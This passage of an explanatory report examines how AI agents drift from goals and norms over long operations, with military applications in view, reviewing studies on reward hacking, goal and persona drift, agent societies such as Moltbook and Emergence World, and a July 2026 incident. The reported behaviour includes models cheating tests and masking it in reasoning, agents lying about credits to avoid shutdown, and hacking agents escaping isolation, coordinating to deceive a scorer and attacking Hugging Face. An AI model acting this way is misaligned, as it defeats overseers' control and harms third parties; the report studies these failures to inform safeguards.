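Here r is the reward, such as a user's rating or a passed test. π(y|x) is the probability that the current model gives answer y to prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the frozen reference model does. The logarithm is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as the current model becomes more likely than the reference model to give that answer. Its average over the current model's answers is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Dongre and colleagues used to track drift in conversations. β sets the size of the penalty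 for departing from the reference model, and setting it to zero removes the penalty.

The formula implies that if training reaches the best possible result, the trained model's odds of giving one answer over another equal the reference model's odds multiplied by e^(d/β), where d is the first answer's reward minus the second's. Suppose a reference model cheats once in a thousand attempts, and cheating earns one point more than honest work.

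| β | The odds of cheating grow by a factor of | Share of attempts in which the trained model cheats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 | 0.7% |
| 0.25 | 55 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 96% |

Real training stops short of this ideal and scales rewards in other ways, so the table is only a guide, but it shows why a weak penalty can fail completely. Golechha and colleagues tried β at 0, 0.005 and 0.02, and their models learned to cheat at most of these values. A β high enough to prevent cheating would also have slowed the learning of useful skills, because the penalty applies to every change in behavior, good or bad.

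The penalty preserves the reference model's mix of answers to the training prompts. This helps to keep the model's language fluent and protects habits that the reward does not affect, but it also preserves the reference model's faults. The software computes the penalty only on training prompts, so the penalty does not directly restrain behaviour elsewhere. A model trained with this penalty on coding exercises could still change how it treats a colleague.

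The penalty also measures how improbable a change is, not how harmful it is. If a model goes from taking a dangerous action 1% of the time to taking it 5% of the time, the divergence is about 0.04. If it goes from opening half its replies with a particular greeting to opening all of them that way, the divergence is about 0.69, so the penalty for the harmless change is nearly 17 times as large.

A stronger penalty for drifting from the original model may have an unwelcome side effect. In some runs, a model's written reasoning worked towards an honest solution, but its final answer cheated. Golechha and colleagues saw this more often in one model with the penalty coefficient β at 0.02 than with no penalty. They report this as an observation and do not claim to have shown the cause. If the effect is general, an overseer who reads the reasoning would see a misleadingly honest account, much like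 the tidy reports from Uruzgan.

Developers can also remove the penalty's limit on total drift by making each newly approved version the next reference model. This has the same weakness as testing each update only against the previous one. The penalty also doesn't prevent drift through an agent's memory, since memory leaves the weights unchanged. Someone would have had to test Shao and colleagues' coding agent with its notes in place to detect its decline.

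### If the reward is mission success

These results apply poorly to the drone software that Ukrainian companies train on combat datasets, because recognition software does not refuse requests and has no general concept of cheating that could spread to other behaviour. The results are more relevant to language models that summarise intelligence, propose plans or carry out tasks with software tools. The evidence is still indirect for those models, since the experiments used simulated customers, household chores and programming exercises. None of the experiments used a model released after January 2026, but the Pentagon aims to field new models within 30 days of their release.

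The memory results seem the most likely to apply to military agents. An agent that stored accounts of successful missions would accumulate examples of taking action, as the agents that learned from harmless web tasks did. Decisions to hold fire might be missing from its memory, as they can be from Ukraine's footage. One falsified report might be enough to set a bad precedent, as one refund did. However, an agent making lethal recommendations would presumably face more checks than a simulated customer-service agent.

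Ratings from commanders could make a military AI system sycophantic, as GPT-4o became. On the night of the 2010 Uruzgan strike, the drone pilot complained that the image analysts were too quick to report children. If he had been rating an AI analyst, he might have marked it down for its most important report. ChatGPT's users could complain in public, and OpenAI could replace the model everywhere within a day. A secret system would have fewer users, and most of the people harmed by its mistakes would have no way to rate it. If the system was also out of contact, its developers could not withdraw a bad version until the connection returned.

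Engineers could have the system learn from its correct refusals too. When Zhao and colleagues let agents remember harmful tasks they had refused as well as tasks they had completed, the agents became safer but also began to refuse harmless requests. Commanders are unlikely to tolerate many refusals of harmless requests during an operation, and could stop them by deleting past refusals from the agent's memory.

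## Language models in long operations

Goal drift is an agent's departure from its assigned goal during a long task. It can happen to a language model while its weights stay the same, because a growing record of messages and its own earlier actions influences the model alongside its instructions, which are often only a few lines. The model predicts what text is likely to follow, so a hundred past actions of one kind are strong evidence that the next will be of the same kind, even if this conflicts with the instructions.

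### A fund manager under pressure

*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) measured goal drift in a simulated investment fund. The agent traded stocks each quarter. Its system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places at the start of the context, gave it the goal of either maximising profit or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it held. The two goals conflicted by design, so each purchase served only one.

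The agent then came under pressure to change course. It received emails from unhappy clients and staff, news of rivals doing better, and distracting technical questions, but nobody ordered it to abandon its goal. After it started buying the wrong stocks, it also received articles praising the fund's strategy. The interrogators at Abu Ghraib had rewarded the guards with similar praise.

The researchers scored drift as the drop, under pressure, in the share of its budget that an agent invested in line with its goal. An agent that invested 80% this way without pressure and 60% under pressure scored 0.2. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, with 20 runs in each condition. When the system prompt only stated the goal, agents told to seek profit scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and agents told to cut emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. The drift nearly disappeared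 when the prompt added that this was the agent's "one and only goal" and that it should ignore the other goal.

That fix was not enough when the agent had to switch goals. In a second test, the system prompt set the goal of cutting emissions but told the agent to pursue profit first, until the fund reached a certain size. The longer this profit phase lasted, the more the agents drifted afterwards. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after profit phases of about 90,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Its one notable lapse was failing to sell stocks left over from the profit phase in the hardest condition. The agents were generally worse at selling old stocks than at choosing new ones.

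To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the detour with meaningless filler of the same length. Most of the drift disappeared, so the distance between the instructions and the decision was not the main cause. When they replaced the agent's past replies with nonsense, agents became less able to do the task as the number of nonsensical replies grew. The researchers call this suggestive evidence that agents copy their own past behavior, but most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

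Copying can also prevent drift. If an agent starts well and nobody asks it to change, its record contains good conduct for it to repeat. This may be why pressure alone had so little effect under the firmer prompt, while a planned change of goal caused problems.

### Inheriting another model's drift

Menon, Saebo and colleagues repeated the trading experiment with newer models in March 2026 (*Inherited Goal Drift*). The models were told to maximise profit. GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all kept to that goal through 30 quarters of pressure, apart from minor fluctuations. Only the older GPT-4o-mini drifted.

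The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini run the fund for 30 quarters, during which it drifted, and had each newer model take over for ten more. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had resisted the pressure on their own, adopted the drift and generally made it worse. The versions of Gemini and Claude that reason in writing before they act usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it. When the inherited record included a 32-quarter detour, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered fully within ten quarters.

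After the detour, most of the models that failed to recover invested new money correctly but kept the old stocks. The system prompt had explicitly told them to use the whole budget, including stocks they already held, so vague instructions do not explain the failure. In a separate comparison without that requirement, GPT-5-mini struggled to keep to the goal, though it had done so under the explicit prompt.

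A soldier who joins a unit already in decline faces a similar record, as the guards of the 372nd did when they arrived at Abu Ghraib. But he also knows that other people set the example, and he depends on them for his safety and perhaps his career. The models had no such dependence. Each started with another model's trades in place of its own, and for several models this record, along with the emails that kept arriving, was enough to make them drift too. Drift therefore passes more easily between models than between soldiers, but it is also easier to prevent, because an operator can start the replacement model without the old record.

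Menon and colleagues also tested whether models could change their behavior when given a new goal. Each model pursued profit for 15 quarters, then the researchers rewrote its system prompt to demand lower emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch, while the reasoning version of Claude and the GPT and Gemini models switched. A military agent that has spent days choosing targets might have the same problem when a ceasefire begins. This test may overstate the danger, because a commander would presumably announce the ceasefire in a new message rather than silently edit the old instructions.

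Testing whether models obey the system prompt would not reliably identify those at risk of inheriting drift. When a user openly contradicted the system prompt, Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more often than any other model except the two from OpenAI, yet it was among the quickest to inherit drift.

Inheritance was weaker in a simulated emergency room, where most of the newer models recovered fully after taking over from GPT-4o-mini. Menon and colleagues suspect this was because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. The task also shows a problem with using goal drift as a measure of safety. The system prompt told the agent to put insured patients first. Messages urging the agent to treat the sickest first put pressure on it to depart from this goal, as did the deaths of patients, since each critical patient had a 20% chance of dying at every step. An agent that never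 drifted would treat an insured patient with a minor complaint before a dying patient without insurance.

Arike and colleagues found that pressure to abandon a goal worked best when it appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which developers train models to value. Goal drift can therefore be the opposite of norm drift. An agent that never departs from its goal is reassuring only if the goal is lawful, and Menon and colleagues warn that such an agent could also be harder to correct.

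Both experiments offered a choice between two clear goals, which real operations rarely do. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* criticizes earlier work on similar grounds and introduces a way to track how often agents break explicit constraints during realistic programming tasks. The newest models that Menon and colleagues tested date from late 2025, and later ones may resist inherited drift better.

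### Losing the assistant's character

A model can also depart from its trained character during a long conversation, which is called persona drift. For most chatbots, that character is a helpful, harmless assistant. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to measure how far a model has moved from that character using its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it writes.

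Three openly available models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, answered the same questions both as the default assistant and as 275 characters, such as a consultant, a ghost and a jester. Each model's activations were averaged for each character. The difference between the assistant's average and the average of the other characters is a direction called the Assistant Axis. A model's position along it shows how closely its current activations resemble those of the default assistant.

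Other models then played users in 100 conversations on each subject, each up to 15 turns long. The tested models stayed close to the assistant's character when they helped with coding or writing, but moved far from it when users worked through emotional troubles as if in therapy or pressed the models about their own nature and awareness.

Coding produced little drift because coding users ask for checklists, explanations or corrections, which call for the assistant's usual manner. The content of the user's latest message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in the model's position, so most of the movement came from what the user had just said and not from the number of turns. But a user's messages also depend on the model's replies, so each can cause the other to drift. Models can also influence each other. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*,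 found that some models pull others towards their own style in debates.

Leaving the assistant's character makes harm more likely but not certain. Lu and colleagues note that the characters of an angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant's, but that a model playing the demon gives more harmful answers. In one conversation, Qwen encouraged a user who believed he was discovering a theory of machine consciousness and whose family was worried, telling him, "You're not losing touch with reality."

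To limit the drift, the researchers set a floor under the model's position on the axis. If h is the model's activation, v the Assistant Axis (scaled to length 1) and τ the floor, they replaced h with:

h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

The term ⟨h, v⟩ is the model's position along the axis. If the floor is 5 and the position is 3, the formula adds 2 to raise it to 5. If the position is above 5, nothing changes. The researchers call this activation capping.

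Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering overall scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, following instructions and emotional intelligence. That figure comes from prompts designed to trick a model into playing a harmful character, not from gradual drift. To test drift, Lu and colleagues replayed a few troubling conversations with the same user messages. With the cap, Qwen responded more cautiously to the user's theories in one conversation, and in another Llama recognised signs of distress where the uncapped model had encouraged suicidal thoughts. These examples are promising, but they aren't enough to estimate a success rate.

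An agent that plans supply routes would probably behave more like the coding assistants. A model that soldiers confide in during a long deployment would be closer to the models in the therapy conversations, and so at greater risk. Capping might help there if the military had access to the model's internal activations. Capping would not stop a model from causing harm while fully in character, as the coding agent with stored notes did when it wrote harmful programs.

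### Whether drift levels off

In experiments with longer detours, drift seems to keep growing, but Dongre and colleagues saw it settle around a stable level. In one of their tests, a model had to keep rewriting a passage as three formal bullet points over eight turns while the user asked for an increasingly conversational style.

Eight turns are too few to establish much about the cause. For Llama 3.1 70B, the researchers fitted a line with a slope of about −1.05, which they took as a sign that something pulls the model back. But a slope of −1 would also be expected if the divergence at each turn were a random draw around a fixed level, unaffected by the turn before. The result is evidence against a steady build-up over those eight turns, but only weak evidence that something would contain drift under heavier pressure.

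Reminders of the goal had mixed effects. In simulated shopping and airline conversations, they reduced average divergence by 6% to 12%, depending on the model. In the bullet-point test, they helped the smaller Llama model, but the estimated stable level for the larger one rose slightly, from 14.8 to 15.7.

A simple calculation shows how drift could either level off or keep growing. Suppose that pressure pushes an agent one point further from its original conduct each turn. Suppose also that some correction, such as a reminder or a reviewer, first removes 10% of the existing gap. Then:

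next gap = 0.9 × current gap + 1

When the gap reaches 10 points, the correction removes one point and the push adds one, so the gap stops growing.

| Turns | Gap with no correction | Gap with 5% corrected each turn | Gap with 10% corrected each turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 8.0 | 6.5 |
| 20 | 20 | 12.8 | 8.8 |
| 50 | 50 | 18.5 | 9.9 |

After ten turns the three agents are fairly close, and a tester with noisy data might not be able to tell them apart. After 50 turns the uncorrected agent has drifted five times as far as the one with 10% correction. A short test can therefore miss the difference that matters most in a long operation. In this model, isolation is dangerous because it removes the correction but not the pressure.

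Drift can stabilize at an unsafe level. If serious harm begins at 8 points, the agent with 10% correction reaches that level on turn 16 and stays above it.

### Simulated wars

Military simulations come closer to the decisions an army might hand to a model. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides simultaneously chose from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced their intentions publicly and were free to lie.

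Deadlines greatly changed the results. Claude won all its open-ended games but only a third of those with a deadline, while GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games and 75% of those with a deadline. Payne describes one model that seemed passive in open-ended games but was willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when a deadline meant defeat.

This is good evidence that a model's restraint depends on circumstances, though the games also had different stakes, so the deadline may not explain all of the contrast. It doesn't show that restraint wears away with time. A model that escalates as a deadline approaches may be responding to the deadline rather than losing its standards, in which case it would be as restrained as before if the deadline were removed. None of the models chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, even under acute pressure, so they had little restraint of that kind to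 lose.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) measures restraint more directly, using simulations in which models choose targets over many turns of a crisis. It counts strikes on purely civilian targets and on sites with both civilian and military uses, and estimates how many civilians each strike would kill. It tracks this estimate from turn to turn, as research on drift requires.

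Even a steady rise in expected deaths would not prove that the model had come to accept more harm, because the crisis might have worsened and left it with harsher choices. The Army's surveys in Iraq left a similar doubt about soldiers late in their tours.

Testers can compare a model's judgement early and late in an operation in a way that no army can with a soldier. They could save the model's context at turn 5 and again at turn 50, then give both copies the same new strike decision, with the same facts about the target. If the later copy accepted more civilian deaths, the context added between those turns would have changed its judgement.

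### Clearing the context

Arike and colleagues cleared an agent's context at the end of its detour but left its instructions and stocks in place. After this change, longer detours did not lead to more drift. The agent's weights had never changed, so without the earlier context it followed its instructions much as it would have at the start. Soldiers can't be reset this way because they keep their memories when they return home.

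Clearing the context does not reverse what the agent has done. The fund still owned the wrong stocks until the agent sold them, and an army cannot undo a strike. Stored memory and changes to the weights also survive, as does the pressure that caused the drift, which starts acting on the agent again at once. In the calculation above, an uncorrected agent that is reset every ten turns would still drift up to 10 points each time, though it would never reach 50.

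Starting a fresh context also removes information the agent needs. The old context may contain the only note that families are sheltering in a building, or that a group of soldiers has offered to surrender. Operators would therefore want to pass on a summary, but if the drifted agent writes it, the agent may describe its own departures from orders as normal practice. It would be safer to restore the original orders and add facts that someone else has checked. Operators should also keep a copy of the old context, since it may be the best evidence of what went wrong.

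An isolated system would have to clear its context without waiting for an operator. It could do this whenever it judged that it had drifted, but its judgement may be unreliable. When researchers asked GPT-4o mini at the end of the trading runs what goal it was pursuing, it usually named the wrong goal or a mixture of the right and wrong ones. Some of the newer models named the right goal but still failed to follow it. Resetting on a fixed schedule would avoid relying on the agent's account, but a reset during an attack could erase a warning the agent had just received.

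## Simulated and online societies of AI agents

AI agents in a group can copy one another as well as themselves, so when one breaks the rules, the rest can follow. In February 2026, Wang, Li and colleagues argued in *The Devil Behind Moltbook* that a society of AI agents that keeps improving itself in complete isolation from people must eventually become less safe. If they are right, an army could never safely leave a group of such agents alone for long, however well it had trained them.

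### The isolation argument

Wang and colleagues represent the human standard as a probability distribution, π*, over the outputs an agent might produce, with nearly all of the probability on safe outputs. The agents have their own distributions, which change as they learn. In each round, they generate a batch of outputs, may filter it by their own criteria, and train only on that batch. They are isolated if their next state depends only on their present one, so they receive no new information about π* after the start.

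Isolated agents therefore can't learn anything new about the human standard. They can only hold on to what their original training gave them.

Each batch is a limited sample, and it may leave out safe behaviours that are rare. If a behaviour has probability p, the chance that a batch of N outputs contains no example of it is:

(1 − p)^N

If a behaviour has a probability of 0.001 per output, a batch of 1,000 outputs contains one example on average, but about 37% of such batches contain none (0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37).

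Training makes the outputs in the batch more likely but does not reinforce a behaviour that is missing from it. Wang and colleagues assume that the missing behaviour then becomes rarer, which makes it more likely to be missing from the next batch.

An idealised case shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose the agents exactly reproduce the frequencies in their last batch, so a behaviour missing from one batch never returns. The table follows a behaviour that starts with probability 0.001.

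| Outputs in each batch | Chance that the first batch has no example | Chance that the behaviour is gone by round 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 91% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 40% |
| 100,000 | almost zero | 0.01% |

With 10,000 outputs per batch, the behaviour is almost certain to survive the first round but has a 40% chance of vanishing within twenty rounds, because its frequency varies randomly from round to round and can reach zero. Real models don't copy frequencies this exactly, but the calculation shows why finding the behaviour after one round is weak evidence that it will last.

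### What the proof establishes

The formal part of the argument uses mutual information, written I, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. If Θ(t) is the state of the agents at round t, isolation implies that:

I(π*; Θ(t+1)) ≤ I(π*; Θ(t))

The inequality shows that the agents' knowledge of the human standard can't grow, but it allows that knowledge to stay the same. For example, agents that learned to play chess and changed in no other way would know as much about the standard as before. Wang and colleagues write in their summary that this information inevitably decays, which the inequality doesn't show. In their formal conclusion, they claim only that isolated systems "typically" degrade.

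Agents can also know the standard without following it. Agents that always did the opposite of what π* required would still carry full information about it. The guards at Abu Ghraib hid what they did because they knew the rule. A society of agents could likewise abandon a norm while keeping all its information about that norm, and this inequality would not reveal the change.

The predicted decline depends on a separate assumption, which Wang and colleagues call locality of maintenance. They assume that when a batch contains nothing similar to a behaviour, the behaviour's probability falls on average by at least a fixed fraction, give or take a small remainder. This is plausible, but they don't derive it from isolation. A neural network doesn't store each behaviour separately, so training on one kind of output can strengthen or weaken another.

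Refusals are a difficult case for the assumption. A model that refuses almost every harmful request may still refuse rarely, because it rarely receives one. The proof counts outputs regardless of the prompt, so it provides no way to distinguish such a model from one that has stopped refusing. Shao and colleagues' coding models did become less safe after training only on code, which supports the assumption in that setting but doesn't show that it holds for every group of agents.

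The proof assumes that the agents learn only from the latest batch, so it does not cover agents that also use a frozen copy of their original model. These agents would still be isolated, because the copy adds no new information about π*, but they would keep the information they started with, and the two sides of the inequality would stay equal. The copy could answer harmful requests in every round and its refusals could be added to the batch, or the agents could be trained with a penalty for diverging from the copy.

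The copy has only the original model's judgement, which may be no help with a weapon or ruse that appeared later. Keeping the copy also doesn't make the current agents follow it, and someone has to ensure that they can't alter it. So the three conditions may be hard to combine in practice, but Wang and colleagues haven't proved that combining them is impossible.

### Testing closed groups

Wang and colleagues also ran an experiment with Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba. In one version, a questioner agent set problems, a solver agent learned from them, and the solver's results were used to retrain the questioner. In the other, agents discussed topics and stored summaries in memory. Both versions ran for 20 rounds. The researchers tested the agents with 50 harmful requests, using an attack that adds a string of characters computed to make a model comply.

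The retrained agents' average harmfulness under attack rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a scale from 1 (no harm) to 5 (extreme harm). Agents with memory lost their resistance more slowly, but their scores on a standard truthfulness test fell faster.

A starting score of 3.6 means the attack already worked well before the agents had learned anything from one another. The experiment therefore shows a weak defence getting weaker, and gives little evidence about how a well-defended model would change. It also had no comparison group of agents that learned in the same way but received human correction, so it can't show that isolation caused the decline.

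The agents may not have been fully isolated either. Their retraining followed a method from *Dr. Zero* (Yue, Upasani and colleagues, 2026), which was designed for agents that search a copy of English Wikipedia. If Wang and colleagues kept the search tool, their agents were still reading human writing. Yue and colleagues also found that training brought little or no improvement after two or three rounds, and their larger model got slightly worse in the third. If Wang's rounds were similar, most of the 20 rounds came after the agents had stopped improving, and general damage from too much training could explain part of the result.

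*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) used a better comparison, between agents that could change themselves and copies that couldn't. The researchers gave personal-assistant agents a series of ordinary tasks and let them rewrite their own instructions, memory procedures or tools in response to feedback. They then searched for later tasks on which the changed agent did something unsafe and its unchanged copy did not, and found such failures for all three models they tested. In one example, an agent that had learned to be thorough later disclosed access details that the recipient didn't need.

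These agents weren't isolated, since simulated users told them whether they had completed each task. But nobody told them whether they had acted safely. The same gap in feedback could cause drift in an agent that talks to people all day. Because Das and colleagues looked for failures, their study can't show how common they are.

Closed groups can also strengthen a norm. In *Behavior is Not Enough*, Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) had 12 agents play 20 rounds of a game about sharing. In each round, an agent received 10 points and chose how many to put into a common pot for its group of four. The researchers multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally among the group. An agent got back only 0.4 points for each point it contributed, so a selfish agent would give nothing.

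No outsider supplied a standard during the game, and the agents' contributions did not fall towards zero. Asking the agents what they thought others would give and ought to give raised contributions in all four models tested. When agents could also talk before choosing, their views of what one ought to give converged, with the standard deviation falling from about 1.0 to 0.3 points.

This result is weak evidence against Wang and colleagues, because the agents' weights never changed and the researchers' questions prompted them to think about norms. A group can also agree on a bad norm. But the result shows that agents isolated from people can still form shared expectations, and that what they say to one another affects which expectations they settle on.

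### Moltbook

Wang and colleagues take their real-world cases from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026, which they call a "representative closed multi-agent ecosystem". The cases include agents founding a lobster-themed religion called Crustafarianism, agents cheering a call to break free of human control, and agents adding details to a plan for destroying civilisation.

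Moltbook wasn't closed to human influence. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that people wrote the files that set each agent's personality, beliefs and posting habits. The security company Wiz found about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.6 million registered agents, and nobody could verify whether an agent or a person had written a given post, according to Fortune (2026).

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate the agents' own activity from their owners'. Most agents woke on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, to read the site and decide whether to post. Li reasoned that an agent left alone should post at regular intervals, and that an owner's intervention would make the timing less regular. Among the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% posted regularly enough to look autonomous and 54.8% posted irregularly enough to suggest human influence.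 The rest were unclear.

The first account to post about Crustafarianism posted at irregular intervals. The call to break free came from WinWard, one of four accounts that together produced about a third of the comments Li collected, almost all on one day. Li concludes from their timing that a single person ran all four. The agents that applauded WinWard may have responded on their own, but Wang and colleagues' example of agents leading one another astray probably began with a human operator.

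Li's percentages are rough estimates. Nobody knows for certain which posts people had prompted, and an agent can post irregularly for technical reasons. Li's main check was an outage after which every owner had to log in again, but Li's two explanations of the results conflict. Most accounts that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, which Li takes as a sign that people returned first. Over the following days, an unusually large share of accounts had regular timing, which Li attributes to automated agents returning before people did.

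Even rough estimates rule Moltbook out as a test of isolation. It also didn't follow the process in the proof, because its agents influenced one another through posts and stored files rather than by retraining on a shared batch. The content didn't get steadily worse either, since hostile posts about humanity fell from 0.43% of the total before the outage to 0.06% afterwards. The agents hardly formed a society, because when one commented on another's post, the other reciprocated only about 1% of the time.

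### Emergence World

A group of OpenAI agents did real damage when it attacked the AI-sharing site Hugging Face in July 2026, but researchers can compare groups of agents more easily in simulations. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) built five copies of a small town and put ten agents in each for 15 days. Every copy had the same rules, roles and starting resources. Each of four towns ran on a single model, and the fifth ran on a mixture. The agents could talk, trade, vote on new laws and keep diaries. They could also break the rules by punching one another, stealing and setting fire to buildings. An agent died if it ran out of energy or if the others voted to remove it.

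All ten agents survived in the town run by Claude Sonnet 4.6, and none committed a violent act, theft or arson. The agents in the town run by xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast attacked one another and burned buildings, and all died within four days. All ten agents survived in the town run by Google's Gemini 3 Flash, but crime was constant. The agents in the town run by OpenAI's GPT-5-mini committed few crimes but failed to cooperate, and all died. Three of the ten agents in the mixed town survived.

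| Model | Violations as a share of actions in its own town | Violations as a share of actions in the mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |

Grok's rate was about ten times lower in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues think its more law-abiding neighbours restrained it, and they conclude that an agent's safety depends partly on the other agents around it. Their reading is reasonable, but the lower rate comes from only three Grok agents in one run. Agents in the all-Grok town may also have been retaliating against attacks, which were less common elsewhere.

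The evidence that agents break more rules when they live among rule-breakers is weaker. Claude's increase amounts to three violations in 8,168 actions, although its two agents lived alongside two Gemini agents that committed 216 of the town's 237 violations. A third Gemini agent in the same town broke the rules in only 0.6% of its actions, so agents with the same model and neighbours could behave very differently.

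Violence was also an incomplete measure of rule-breaking. The Claude town had the most confirmed deception of the five towns. In 18 cases, an agent told others that it had run out of credits and would shut down unless they sent some, although records showed that it still had credits. Agents had an obvious motive to lie, since they needed credits to keep running. The total isn't fairly comparable with Grok's, because Grok's agents died much sooner and had far less time to deceive others. It still shows that a group can obey the most visible rules while tolerating dishonesty.

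Very little of this is norm drift. In the Gemini town, the total number of crimes rose in nearly a straight line, so the agents broke the rules about as often on the last day as on the first. Their standards seem to have been low from the start. Crime in the mixed town rose quickly and then levelled off. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the agents may have developed some restraint, but seven of the ten agents died, which could also explain the levelling off.

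The study can't show what isolation does, because the researchers never varied it. Agents in all five towns had live weather, news and internet access, and the rules appeared in their instructions and beside the forbidden tools. The published figures come from one representative run of each town. Akkil and colleagues say that repeated runs ended in similar ways with different numbers, and they warn against using the results to rank models. They also used cheaper models instead of each company's best. A useful next experiment would be to run several copies of the same town with and without a human who could object to what the agents did.

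### Substitutes for contact with home

Wang and colleagues propose remedies for isolation but don't test them. One is an outside reviewer, either a person or a fixed set of rules, that checks each batch of data before the agents train on it. The reviewer could block harmful material, unlike Adam Winfield's father, who called the Army about the Kandahar murders but had no power to stop them.

Review addresses only half of the problem in the isolation argument. Deleting harmful outputs doesn't restore the missing refusals, so someone would also have to write or generate them. Human reviewers also can't read everything. If one output in a thousand is harmful, a reviewer who reads 100 chosen at random has a 90% chance of seeing none. Fixed rules can check every output and work without a connection, but they miss dangers that their writers didn't foresee.

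Another remedy is to compare the agents with their original model at regular intervals and reset them if they have moved too far. Ideally, operators would measure the agents' distance from the human standard, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can write that standard down or sample from it. Operators have to use the original model instead, and distance from that model includes harmless changes. A full reset would also discard useful learning, such as how to recognise a new decoy. Since this remedy needs only a frozen copy of the original model, it could work without outside contact, which counts against the claim that isolated agents can't stay safe.

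Fresh human data is the closest equivalent to letters from home, but it helps only if it is relevant to the norm. The agents in Emergence World had access to the news when they burned buildings, and the users in Das and colleagues' study gave feedback that did not address safety. Examples of people refusing an unlawful order would be more relevant than a weather report. Wang and colleagues also suggest making the agents' outputs more random to preserve variety. This might bring back some rare safe behaviours, but it would also bring back rare unsafe ones, and it adds no information about what people want.

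The amount of human data needed may depend on which norm has taken hold. In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents try to choose the same word, and added some agents that never changed their choice. In groups running on a DeepSeek model, a committed minority of 3% could replace one word with another, but reversing the change took more than 63%. The words were arbitrary and had no moral weight, but if norms of restraint behave similarly, the small share of outside data that Wang and colleagues have in mind might prevent a change and yet be far too little to undo it.

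Their last suggestion is to make the agents forget, by weakening old learning or deleting memories. Deleting memories judged unsafe could work if the judgments are reliable. They also propose deleting the oldest memories, but this might make the drift worse, because a drifting agent formed those memories when it was closest to its original standard.

Akkil and colleagues favour having the software around an agent check each action and block it unless certain conditions are met, regardless of what the agent has come to accept. Their town already worked this way for voting, which agents could do only at the town hall, but arson was forbidden but not blocked. Such a block would keep working in a machine that had lost contact with its operators. It suits simple limits, such as an area where a weapon may not fire. It is harder for software to check whether a particular person is surrendering,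 and if a weapon is allowed to fire at all, that judgement is left to the system that may have drifted.

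## The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents for hacking skills. It intended each agent to work alone, but the technical limits that should have kept the agents apart and off the internet failed. About 1,200 agents found a shared channel and used it as a message board, and about 700 of them went on to attack the AI-sharing company Hugging Face. The agents left more evidence of how a group comes to accept such conduct than soldiers usually do, because they wrote out their reasoning before acting.

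OpenAI published its own report on 26 August. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an outside account the same day for the research groups METR and Redwood Research, titled *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

### Impossible tasks

In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent had to break into a program through one named flaw and bring back a piece of hidden text as proof. The instructions ruled out any other method. In some of the programs, the named flaw does not allow a break-in. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

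Late on 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted the first message on the main board, asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. At first they mostly helped one another look for valid solutions, which was already against the rules. Within hours they had also worked out how to produce the hidden text for any task without breaking in.

The agents did not think they could use this trick, because they had read a research paper about the test and believed the scorer would check how each agent had obtained the text. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have passed at once with the trick. Instead they spent days trying to fool the check they expected. According to Wijk and colleagues, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

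### The coordinator and the volunteers

On 9 July the agent that had started the board handed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger computing budget. The newcomer divided up the work of deceiving the scorer and sent out hundreds of assignments, and many recipients passed parts of theirs on. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work from the newcomer, directly or through other agents.

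This agent did the most to set the example for cheating, but it had less control than Calvin Gibbs over his squad in Kandahar. It sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and other agents led the attack on Hugging Face. It had no rank and could not punish anyone. But OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate in some settings, so the agents may have treated a request from another agent as an instruction.

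The group also developed its own rules. An agent could own a shared resource, and others could call for a hold or veto a plan. One agent that had gained access to an outside cloud service applied the board's rules instead of OpenAI's, reasoning, in the investigators' paraphrase, that the board had not prohibited using the service.

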